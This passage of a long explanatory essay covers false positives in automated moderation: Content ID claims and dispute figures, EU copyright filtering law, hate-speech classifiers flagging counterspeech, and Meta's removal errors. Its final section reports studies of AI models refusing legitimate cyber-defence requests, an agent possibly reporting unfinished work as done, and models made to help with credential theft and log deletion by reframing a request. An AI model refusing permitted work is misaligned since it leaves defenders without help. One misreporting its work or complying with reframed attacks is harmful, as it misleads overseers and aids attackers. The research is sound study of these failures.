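The rightsholders' claims may have been valid outside Germany. A reader of Techdirt's *How The EU May Be About To Kill The Public Domain* pointed out that the recordings were probably still under copyright in the United States, where the law now protects a 1961 recording until 2067. But Content ID lets rightsholders limit a claim to certain countries, so a label could have claimed the Beethoven in the United States and left it unclaimed in Germany.

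Content ID sometimes makes wrong claims because a reference file includes material the rightsholder doesn't own. YouTube reports that a news channel once submitted a broadcast that included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system then claimed the same footage on other news channels and even on NASA's own. YouTube also gives the example of a talk show that submits a whole episode, including a clip from a guest's new film, and ends up claiming the filmmaker's official upload. A bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, compared with a handful for a bad request through the web form. A YouTube team looks for such files and asks the rightsholder to cut the segment or withdraw the file. If the rightsholder doesn't respond, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim that came from it.

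Criticism and parody are even harder cases because they do copy the original work. A critic who shows a film scene to criticize it uses the same footage as a pirate. YouTube concedes that it's "impossible for matching technology to take into account complex legal considerations" such as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying for purposes like criticism and teaching.

YouTube once removed a copyright lecture by the Harvard law professor William Fisher at Sony Music's request because it included snippets of Jimi Hendrix covers. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright Complaint Kills Harvard Professor's Copyright Lecture* called the lecture a perfect example of fair use. It isn't clear whether an automatic match triggered the request, but a filter that only compared sound would have had no basis for treating the lecture differently from a bootleg.

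A video file can contain some clues to its purpose. Copyright Match, a simpler YouTube tool, labels videos that have the same pictures as the original but different sound, which is typical of people filming their reactions. It leaves the decision to the rightsholder. The label gives a human a reason to look at the video before asking for its removal, though it doesn't establish that a reaction video is lawful.

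### Why few disputes need not mean few errors

The share of claims that uploaders dispute has hardly changed since YouTube began publishing it.

| | First half of 2021 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 722,649,569 | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims disputed | 3,698,019 | 12,840,608 |
| Share disputed | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| Disputes resolved for the uploader | over 60% | 67.42% |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. YouTube presents disputes as rare and says that uploaders who do dispute have "real recourse". Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022) also stressed that uploaders had disputed few claims and that only about 60% of those disputes had succeeded. Keller's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* (2021), on the same blog, took YouTube's report as evidence that "overblocking is real".

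Suppose for now that every claim an uploader defeated was wrong. In 2025 that would be 67.42% of 12.84 million, or about 8.7 million claims, which is 0.35% of the total. But this counts only the wrong claims that somebody disputed successfully. If *q* is the share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute and defeat, then

share of all claims that are wrong = 0.35% / *q*.

The error rate is 0.35% only if every wronged uploader disputes and wins. If one in ten does, the rate is 3.5%, or roughly 87 million wrong claims a year. If one in 50 does, it is about 17%. YouTube's reports don't include this share, so inferring few errors from few disputes requires assuming that nearly all wronged uploaders dispute and win.

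There are good reasons to think it's well below 1. Someone who earns nothing from a video may not care that a record label is running advertisements on it. Others don't know that their use is lawful. Anyone who persists risks a takedown notice and a strike, and EFF notes that a counter-notification requires personal details and leaves people afraid of a lawsuit they can't afford. Since March 2021, YouTube has also warned people about likely claims during upload, so they can cut the music before publishing. If someone cuts a lawful quotation at that point, the dispute figures don't include it.

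According to YouTube, uploaders in 2025 contested 9.9% of removals made through the web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. One likely reason is that a removal takes the whole video down, so uploaders have more at stake. Some of the gap is also due to worse claims, since anyone can use the form, and YouTube judged more than 6% of the requests made through it to be likely false assertions of ownership.

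The 8.7 million defeated claims could also overstate the number of wrong ones, because some were probably valid. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, covering the second half of 2023, explains that uploaders win when the claimant releases the claim or fails to answer in time. A label might not bother to defend a valid claim on a video with 40 views. A strict lower bound on wrong claims would exclude such cases, but the published totals don't separate them.

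YouTube also defends automatic claims by pointing out that uploaders dispute them less often than manual ones. According to YouTube, uploaders disputed fewer than 0.6% of automatic claims and over 1% of manual claims in the first half of 2021. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may be making more mistakes only because they get the harder cases. Rightsholders make manual claims on videos that the scan missed, including some with only a fleeting clip, which is more likely to be a quotation.

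A controlled test can find errors that never lead to a dispute. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert describe uploading several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode to see which ones Content ID would flag. It flagged 45% of those it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They attribute the wrong flags to copyright trolls, who claim works they have no right to. They attribute the misses mainly to YouTube's rules on who can use Content ID, since independent labels used it less effectively than major ones. They also found that Content ID failed to account for differences in copyright between countries.

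The 45% false-positive rate is the share of lawful test videos that were wrongly claimed, whereas the dispute figures concern the share of claims that are wrong. The test therefore does not show that 45% of Content ID's 2.5 billion claims are wrong. If only 100 of 10,000 uploads containing recognisable music were lawful, then at the test's rates Content ID would claim 45 of the lawful videos and 5,445 of the 9,900 infringing ones. Fewer than 1% of its claims would be wrong, but nearly half the lawful uploaders would have received a claim.

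The figure of 100 is invented, and ordinary lawful uploads may well fare better than the test videos did. But nearly all Content ID claims could be sound, as YouTube says, even if lawful music is claimed again and again, as people like Kaiser say. Infringement on YouTube is probably so common that wrongful claims are a small share of all claims, whereas most blocks by a filter against misuse of an AI model hit innocent people because such misuse is rare.

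### Article 17 and the Court of Justice

The European Union has tried to require filtering without blocking lawful uses. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive makes video and music platforms directly liable when users upload copyrighted works without permission. A platform can avoid liability if it makes its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out the specific works that rightsholders have told it about. It must also remove other works promptly on notice and try to prevent them from being uploaded again.

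The same article forbids platforms and rightsholders from blocking or removing lawful uploads. It guarantees users the right to quote, criticise and review, and to make caricatures, parodies and pastiches. Users must be able to complain when a platform blocks or removes their upload, and a human must review the decision.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) to annul Article 17's filtering duties. It argued that platforms could comply only by checking uploads in advance, and that filters would block lawful material or delay it until it was no longer news. The court agreed with much of this in its *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). It accepted that filtering restricts freedom of expression and that large platforms have to filter automatically, noting that none of Article 17's defenders could name an alternative at the hearing. But it upheld Article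 17 because of the article's safeguards, which it interpreted strictly.

The CJEU repeated an earlier ruling that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content". A platform must make its best efforts to keep infringing works out, but it must ensure that lawful uploads stay up. The court added that nobody can require a platform to block content if finding it unlawful would take an independent assessment of the content and of the exceptions to copyright.

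This is awkward for Content ID because YouTube itself says that matching can't assess fair use. Read literally, the ruling would stop a platform from blocking a clip based on a match alone whenever the clip could plausibly be a quotation or a parody. But the court didn't say what counts as distinguishing "adequately" between lawful and unlawful uploads, or give an acceptable error rate. It left national governments and courts to strike the balance. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The meaning of additional in the Poland ruling* argues that users must be able to flag an upload as lawful before a filter blocks it, as well as complain afterwards.

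For Content ID, a larger gap in Article 17 is that its right to complain covers blocking and removal but not monetisation, which rightsholders choose for more than nine in ten claims. Kaiser's Beethoven upload stayed up with a notice that advertisements might appear on it, so he could not have complained under this rule. Grosse Ruse-Khan argues in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* that the debate has concentrated on blocking and should pay more attention to monetisation.

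### Germany's presumption for small uses

Germany's law implementing Article 17, in force since August 2021, relies on something a filter can measure. A filter can't recognise a parody, but it can count how many seconds match. The law presumes that an upload is lawful, and forbids automatic blocking, if the upload contains less than half of someone else's work, combines it with other material, and makes only minor use of it. A minor use must earn little or no money and stay within these limits:

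| Material | Limit |
|---|---|
| Film or video | 15 seconds |
| Sound recording | 15 seconds |
| Text | 160 characters |
| Photograph or graphic | 125 kilobytes |

Images are exempt from the rule about using less than half, since half a photograph is rarely much use to anyone.

For a longer excerpt, the platform must tell the uploader when a filter is about to block the upload and let them flag the use as legally permitted, for instance as a quotation. If the other two conditions hold, the video then goes online. The platform must inform the rightsholder, who can complain. The video normally stays up until the platform has decided on the complaint, which it must do within a week.

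Because people can also flag infringing uploads as lawful, the law requires platforms to temporarily withdraw the flagging option from users who repeatedly misuse it. It also allows a trusted rightsholder to have an upload blocked at once if a person has checked it and believes it is unlawful and would do serious commercial damage if left up. In effect, platforms accept the user's word provisionally and check it when somebody objects, which is nearly the reverse of how Content ID treats a claimant.

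The rule suits quotation and parody much better than it suits the two musicians' cases. Facebook's system matched 47 seconds of Rhodes's video, three times the limit, so he would have needed to flag it. The presumption wouldn't cover a complete public-domain recording like the ones Kaiser wanted to share, because it contains more than half of the work. Kaiser would have had to rely on the general ban on blocking lawful uploads, which has no measurable criterion that a filter could apply.

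There isn't much evidence on how the rule has worked. Doseva, Schmid-Petri and colleagues (2022), in *Uploaders' perceptions of the German implementation of the EU copyright reform*, studied what uploaders thought of it, not whether platforms now block fewer lawful clips. Another study, on what the law changed on platforms, is titled *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, which suggests some doubt that it changed much.

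France didn't adopt the German thresholds, so comparing the two countries might help show the thresholds' effect. *Copyright moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) describes such a comparison, based on 83,676 videos from 2022. The researchers concluded that YouTube significantly under-reports removals for copyright. YouTube attributed many removals to "unknown reasons" or to the deletion of the uploader's account, and the researchers think copyright was often indirectly behind these. Without reliable reasons for the removals, it is hard to tell whether the German law caused any difference between the countries. It would help to know how many uploads Germans have flagged as permitted and how many of those flags were false, but only the platforms could count them.

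## Hate-speech filters and people who quote in order to object

People who object to hate speech often have to repeat it. Someone might post an insult that a stranger sent her, or quote a politician's remark to condemn it. Her post contains the same words as the original, so a filter that reacts to the words will block both. Copyright filters also mishandle quotations, but with hate speech the context the filter lacks is often only a few words away, because people who quote hate speech to condemn it usually make that clear.

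Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that bananas have a peel is using the word, while someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters, or that Dan said "bananas", is mentioning it. These examples come from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle text. Counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful or false claims, contains many mentions.

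Classifiers tend to miss the distinction between using hateful language and mentioning it because of how researchers collect and label training data. According to Gligorić and colleagues, researchers typically search for keywords that often appear in harmful posts, then ask annotators whether each text contains hateful or disrespectful language. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it does contain hateful language, so an annotator could reasonably answer yes. Mentions are also rarer than uses, so a classifier that treats every slur as an attack will still get most of its training examples right. People writing casually online also often leave out the quotation marks that would identify a mention.

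### HateCheck's quoted and denounced hate

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed *HateCheck* to find specific weaknesses in hate-speech filters that an average accuracy score hides. They first interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. One said the moderation system picked up posts by people who were "quoting someone, calling that person out".

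The finished test has 3,728 short sentences, of which 1,165 are not hateful but share features with sentences that are. In 173 of these, the speaker quotes hate to denounce it, as in "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." In another 141, the speaker denounces hate by referring to it directly, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting."

Röttger and colleagues tried the sentences on two commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. They also tested two copies of BERT, an early language model, which they had trained on different collections of labelled tweets.

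| System | Quoted hate wrongly flagged | Referenced hate wrongly flagged | Actual hate caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 84% | 82% | 90% |
| BERT, first set of tweets | 73% | 71% | 76% |
| BERT, second set of tweets | 67% | 70% | 66% |
| SiftNinja | 20% | 21% | 9% |

Perspective caught the most hate but also flagged more than four in five denouncements of it. SiftNinja flagged far fewer denouncements because it let nearly everything through, and it was still more than twice as likely to flag a denouncement as an actual attack.

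Three of the four systems could tell hateful swearing from harmless swearing, and Perspective classified 98% of the harmless cases correctly. So classifiers can learn that a word has more than one use. But these systems hadn't learned that whole hateful phrases can also be used harmlessly. Perspective correctly classified only 4% of sentences like "No [group] deserves to die."

The sentences average fewer than nine words and the researchers made them up, so these percentages don't measure how often real counterspeech disappeared from social media. They also cover only English. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the tests, including those for quoted and countered hate, to languages such as Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese.

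### Teaching a model the difference

Gligorić and colleagues used more realistic material: hateful statements paired with replies by human experts, and false claims about COVID-19 vaccines paired with replies from social media users and recruited volunteers. The longest run of words that a reply shared with the statement it answered averaged between three and four words.

The researchers gave language models the two tasks of deciding whether a text used harmful language or mentioned it, and deciding whether the text was hate speech or misinformation, which is the task a moderator cares about. GPT-4, the best model they tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It did better on the second task, wrongly classing 9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Perspective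 flagged 21% of the replies to hate speech as attacks on identity.

When GPT-4 misclassified a mention as a use, it also wrongly labelled the reply as harmful 16% of the time, compared with 5% when it identified the mention correctly. This correlation fits the researchers' explanation, but some replies may simply be harder to classify both for mention and for harm.

Whether a reply was flagged also depended on whom it defended and which words it used. GPT-4 flagged 12% of replies defending Jewish people and about 1% of those defending women. Replies containing words such as "vaccine", "mRNA" and "please" were more likely to be flagged as misinformation, while those with "fake" or "lies" were more likely to pass. A polite correction of a false claim was therefore more likely to be flagged than one that called the claim a lie.

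Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without, although quotation marks ought to help prevent such errors. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people use quotation marks for more severe language. The gap for hate speech was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance.

The researchers then told GPT-4 in the prompt that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave it worked examples, and had it reason step by step before answering. Its false-positive rate on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, but the share of actual hate it caught also fell, from 80% to 77.6%. For misinformation, the false-positive rate fell from 10.2% to 4.2%, and the share caught fell from 92% to 89.6%.

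The new prompt is worth using if hateful posts and replies are about equally common. With 1,000 of each, it would spare about 73 replies from being blocked and let through about 24 more hateful posts. If hateful posts outnumbered replies by three to one, it would let through about as many extra hateful posts as it spared replies. Whether to use it would then depend on how bad each error is and whether the platform could catch the extra hateful posts in some other way.

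### What newer models get right

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Perspective is being phased out. For *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), Willats, Pennington and colleagues reran HateCheck on three moderation systems in April and May 2025. They work for Contextual AI, which offers a competing system. The table shows how many mistakes each system made.

| System and setting | Harmless sentences flagged, of 1,165 | Hateful sentences missed, of 2,563 |
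|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hate categories only | 23 (2%) | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3, hate category only | 31 (3%) | 494 (19%) |
| Perspective, identity attack only | 249 (21%) | 482 (19%) |
| OpenAI, all categories | 413 (35%) | 0 |

Willats and colleagues don't give separate figures for denouncements, but HateCheck has 314 of them, so even if all 23 of OpenAI's mistakes were denouncements, it flagged only about 7%. Perspective had flagged over 80% in 2020. That is a large improvement, although HateCheck had been public for more than four years and its sentences could have ended up in training data.

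Perspective flagged 52% of the harmless sentences in 2020 and 21% in 2025, but the share of hate it missed rose from about 10% to 19%, so some of the apparent improvement came from flagging less overall.

A filter's settings affect how it treats harmless text as much as the choice of model does. OpenAI's system flagged 18 times as many harmless sentences with all its categories switched on. Some of those flags may be fair, since HateCheck counts "I will hurt you" as harmless because it doesn't target a protected group. But a website that treats any flag as hate speech would block many people who had written nothing hateful.

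Moderation services did much worse on text that wasn't written as a test. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries during 2024 to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to Perspective. In one collection of short posts by real people, OpenAI's service flagged 41% of the posts that annotators had labelled as not hateful, and Google's flagged 77%. The researchers read a sample of each service's mistakes and found that 6% to 9% were counterspeech, though this doesn't show how likely counterspeech is to be flagged. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" contributed heavily to the wrong flags.

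The most recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, posts from the social network Bluesky and its moderation policy. Giving the models detailed rules and exceptions, instead of just the names of the forbidden categories, roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and brought their decisions closer to those of human annotators. With the full policy, none of the four main models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and charities.

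On 1,000 random posts, though, precision was only 55% for Gemini 3.5 and 31% for GPT-5.6. This is the base-rate problem again, since people had judged just 27 of those posts harmful. Gemini's precision implies about 18 correct flags and 15 wrong ones. The benchmark covers pornography and graphic images as well as hate, and doesn't single out quotations. Testing these newer models on the 2024 pairs of statements and replies would be useful.

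### The wampum belt

In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted to Facebook a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells that records stories and agreements. The belt, titled "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", was about the Kamloops residential school in Canada, where a First Nation had announced in May that it had found unmarked graves. The phrase comes from Richard Henry Pratt, the US Army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Native American children.

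The artist put the title in quotation marks and listed the belt's scenes, including "Theft of the Innocent" and "Bring Our Children Home". They explained what wampum belts are for, apologised for any pain the work might cause survivors, and wrote that their "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision of 2021 describes how Facebook came to remove the post as hate speech. The Board hears appeals against the moderation decisions of Meta, Facebook's owner, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. A day after the post went up, two classifiers flagged it. One analysed the content and found, with only limited confidence, that it broke the rules. The other predicted that many people would see the post, and because widely shared hate speech can do more harm, Meta's system sent it to a human reviewer. The automated system used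 context only to estimate how far the post would spread.

The reviewer, in the Asia-Pacific region, judged the post hate speech and took it down the same day. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer in the same region agreed with the first. By then people had viewed the post more than 4,000 times, and nobody had reported it. Meta restored it on 27 August, after the Board had selected the case, but didn't tell the artist until 30 September.

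Meta agreed that the removal was a mistake. Its policy allowed people to share someone else's hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness if they made their intent clear. Meta told the Board that a reviewer wouldn't have needed to know the history of the phrase, because the artist had stated their purpose in the post. The Board found the intent clear even without that statement. It pointed to the quotation marks, the artist's account of the story, and the comments, which showed that readers had understood.

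It is unclear why two moderators missed all this, because they didn't record their reasons. The Board suspected a lack of time, training or knowledge of North American history. It also criticised Meta's internal guidance, which told moderators to lean towards removal when intent was unclear but offered little help in recognising counterspeech. Meta didn't tell the second reviewer that the artist had contested an earlier decision, because it thought this would bias the review. The Board asked Meta to test whether telling reviewers about such appeals would make them more accurate.

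The Board couldn't find out how common such mistakes were. Meta measured the overall accuracy of its hate-speech enforcement, but not its accuracy on posts that condemned hate. Reviewers recorded only whether a post broke the rules, so Meta had no ready sample of posts that quoted hate speech legitimately.

### Meta's estimate of its mistakes

In January 2025 Meta announced changes that it said would allow more speech and reduce mistakes. It had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate, which covers every kind of rule but excludes action against large spam attacks. Even at two million removals a day, that would mean 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily.

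Meta said it would keep searching automatically for illegal content and the most severe violations, but would rely more on users' reports for the rest. It also promised more staff to review appeals. EFF welcomed this in principle but doubted that Meta would carry out its reforms carefully. Under this approach, the wampum belt post would probably have stayed up if Meta had treated it as a less severe case, because nobody reported it, but so would real hate speech that nobody reports. After the announcement, Helle Thorning-Schmidt of the Oversight Board warned that hate speech can lead to real-life harm, Index on Censorship reported.

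MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, quotes a later statement by Meta that it had halved its mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By the third quarter, Meta was reporting that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content published, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. That figure can't be compared with the earlier one because it is a share of everything people post, not of what Meta removes. A platform that removed one post in 2,000 and was wrong every time would also be under 0.1%. The same report lists more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook.

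### What the surrounding text can settle

A filter can often detect whether someone is quoting hate speech to condemn it from the rest of the post, and perhaps the post it answers, without identifying the person. This makes counterspeech easier to recognize than licensed use of a song, because nothing in a recording shows who has paid. But more context doesn't guarantee the right decision, because the reviewers who misjudged the wampum belt post had a full explanation in the post itself.

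The added text also has to be real. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote background for each post and a classifier read both. With the background, the classifier missed 158 hateful posts it had previously caught and flagged 187 harmless ones it had previously passed. The researchers suggest that long, neutral background can make a short attack look like description, and that asking a model how a post might relate to hate speech can lead it to invent a connection. Using the actual conversation would avoid invented connections, though the surrounding text could still obscure an attack.

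Reclaimed slurs are harder to moderate because their meaning depends on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports how eight language models and Perspective judged 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups use with pride or affection. Agreement with annotators from those groups was low throughout, and for the slur against Black people it was mostly no better than chance. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. Another model became more lenient towards both reclaimed and hateful posts when a sentence allowing reclaimed language was added to its policy. The models in this test are old, but a newer one would still have to guess the speaker's identity if the post didn't reveal it.

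People also use quotation as cover for abuse. Someone can repeat a slur at its target and say they are only quoting, or post a racist claim while pretending to ask whether others find it shocking. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt might let such posts through. Meta's guidance warned moderators that a statement of good intent doesn't always change what a post means.

A person's earlier posts and the replies they get may show that they are only pretending to object to the hate speech they quote, but a filter that checks posts before publication can't use the replies. The Oversight Board has recommended letting users explain in an appeal that their post condemns hate, so that a reviewer at least knows what to look for. Abusers could falsely claim this too, but a platform could suspend the option to explain for repeat offenders, as under Germany's copyright law.

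## Student cyber defenders refused by AI models

People who defend computer networks have to ask about the same malware and break-in methods as attackers do. Unlike the artist who posted the wampum belt and explained their purpose in the post, someone who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart usually gives no explanation. The main difference between a defender and an attacker is authority, which a language model can't check.

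*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused to help people who did have authority. The researchers work for Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. They collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC), where student teams (blue teams) keep live computer systems running while professional hackers (red teams) attack them. The competition permits all of this, so the researchers treated every request as legitimate and every refusal as a mistake.

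Each request was a single question with no follow-up. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 and now well out of date.

### Refusals by model, wording and task

A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I can't help". The researchers meant this to cover outright refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and vague answers that avoided the question. They also sorted the requests by keyword search.

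| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
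| Log analysis | 0% |

The attack vocabulary was a list of 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". System hardening, which had the highest refusal rate, is clearly defensive work. It means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into.

### Attack words or similar meaning

The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request with one of the 11 words, but nearly nine in ten refusals were for requests with none of them. The percentages imply that about 118 requests contained one of the words, and that the models refused 36 of those and 255 of the others.

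Campbell and colleagues therefore tested what best predicts a refusal. They turned each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They trained one classifier to predict refusals from the embeddings and another to predict them from the keywords for attack and authorisation. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

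The embeddings scored 0.827 and the keywords 0.572. Refused requests also tended to resemble one another. Among the ten requests most similar to a refused request, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% among the ten most similar to an answered request. The researchers concluded that the models refuse requests whose meaning is close to something harmful, and don't simply react to forbidden words. If so, avoiding the word "exploit" while asking for the same thing won't help a student much.

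This is probably right, but the gap between the two scores overstates the evidence for it. The 11 words appear in only about 12% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones, so a classifier using only these words would score about 0.54 however strongly the models reacted to them. A longer list might do much better. Embeddings also reflect a text's wording, not just its meaning. The test rules out these 11 words as the main explanation, but not word choice in general. In a blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) still blames "surface-level lexical cues".

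The prediction test also casts some doubt on the 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening. Task type predicted refusals barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.569, which would be surprising if a large share of the requests were about hardening. The rate may be based on very few requests, since seven refusals out of 16 would produce it.

### Errors in the labels and comparisons

The program marked answers as refusals if they contained certain phrases, including "potentially malicious". It would have marked even a helpful answer telling a student that a file was potentially malicious, so it may have overcounted refusals, especially in malware analysis.

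Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. They judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had labelled half as refusals, and the two agreed on 80% of the answers. The researchers call their published rates upper bounds because the program overcounted refusals in this sample, but it may not have done so in the full set. These figures imply that the program wrongly flagged 35 of the 200 answers and missed 5 real refusals. A much larger share of the full set was unflagged, so even a low rate of misses adds up. At the same error rates, about 100 of the 291 counted refusals were really answers, and about 100 real refusals went uncounted. The overall rate would still be about 12%, but a third of the answers counted as refusals in the comparisons would be wrongly labelled.

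The paper also calls the requests with and without attack words "semantically equivalent", but the second group was simply all the other requests. A request that mentions a payload may well be for something more dangerous than one that doesn't, so a higher refusal rate could be reasonable. The comparison therefore shows only a correlation between attack words and refusals. Isolating the effect of a word would require sending the same request with and without it. An appendix is presented as covering this test, but the instructions printed there are for a language model to remove signs of authorisation and keep the attack terms.

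The study also included no requests from attackers, so it can't show whether models that refuse defenders less often also help attackers more. A model that helped everyone, including attackers, would have a refusal rate of 0%, the best possible score. Llama refused about a third as often as Claude, but it may also be more likely to help with an attack.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more, because attackers can use models that lack safeguards or jailbreak the others. That is true of some attackers, but the study didn't measure how many. Other attackers use commercial models. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign.

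### When claiming permission makes things worse

The models refused students who mentioned their authorisation almost twice as often as those who didn't. Requests with both a sign of authorisation and an attack word had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, though the other percentages imply that there were only ten such requests.

The keyword search for authorisation was also rather loose. Besides "blue team", "authorized" and "NCCDC", it included "pentest", short for penetration testing, which is still a kind of attack, and "defender", which would match a question about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the students were asking for.

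To reduce refusals, the researchers had a language model reword requests to remove the signs of authorisation. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. One student asked for a "sprayer", a program that tries common passwords on many systems, for a cybersecurity competition try-out. Llama refused the original request but answered the reworded one. The rewrite changed "competition try-out" to "challenge" and "creds" to "credentials", and replaced a phrase about training "cyber athletes", so it isn't clear which change made the difference.

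The fall in the refusal rate amounts to only about ten requests. The paper describes rewording refused requests, and if the researchers sent only those again, the rate could hardly have risen, because the requests the models had already answered were not retested. Models can respond differently to the same request, as Gemini's users found, so some of the refused requests would probably have been answered without rewording. Sending the originals again would have shown how many.

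A later experiment avoids most of these problems. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models (which anybody can download and run) the same harmless prompts with and without a claim of legal authority. They set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which removes most of the random variation. Three of the four refused significantly more often when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or counsel to a supreme court. Two of them refused prompts with these polite claims more often than a prompt telling the model its usual restrictions didn't apply.

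The researchers also asked the four models to extract key facts from Swiss court judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the paragraphs in English, and 69.0% of the same paragraphs when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Two of the other models refused almost none, with or without that claim. All four were much smaller than the commercial models that most people use.

Campbell and colleagues see the authorisation result as a failure to use context. They point out that authorisation in real security work is explicit, tied to a person's role and open to audit, so a model ought to take it into account. They suggest that a claim of permission may confirm to the model that a request is sensitive, or may resemble the false claims in jailbreaks. They worry most about autonomous agents, whose standing instructions are likely to state that they are authorised to analyse threats. A student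 can rephrase a refused question, but an agent may leave the system exposed and report that the job is done.

The opposite view is that models are right to distrust a user's stated purpose, because anyone can type one. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, cite the GTG-1002 case to show that requests can sound defensive or administrative and still serve an attack. They gave three leading models two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download them and delete the logs. All three refused one version and complied with the other, solely because the introductory text differed. Such models will help any attacker who chooses the right introduction.

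Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused more often when a request included a claim of permission. Distrust is a good reason to ignore such a claim, but refusing more because of it makes sense only if attackers make such claims more often than honest users do. The study can't show whether they do, because every claim in the NCCDC data was true. If the effect is real, it penalises honest users for explaining themselves, and attackers can avoid it by leaving the claim out.

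Linder and colleagues propose judging requests by their technical content and ignoring the stated purpose. They would rate how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the task takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. This should help with requests about system hardening, which benefits defenders and is common in ordinary work. It would help less with a request to write an exploit to test one's own network, because the exploit is the same whoever asks. For such cases, they suggest giving users with verified identities more freedom.

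### Newer models

The closest thing to a repeat on 2026 models is a test in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. It includes harmless security tasks, which a model should complete, and harmful and dual-use requests, which xAI thinks a model should refuse. Each model ran with its usual safeguards.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful or dual-use requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 6.9% |
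| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 7.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 35.7% |

Unlike the Scale AI study, this test measures both kinds of error, and the refusal rates for harmless requests are far below 12.2%. But xAI wrote the test, and its own models scored best. More seriously, the test counts refusing a dual-use request as a success. The student's password sprayer could easily be classed as dual-use, and refusing it would then raise the model's score.

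OpenAI reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on its earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder benign users, and it lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI's figure seems to conflict with xAI's test, where GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the harmful and dual-use requests than GPT-5.5 did, but the two companies may be counting different things.

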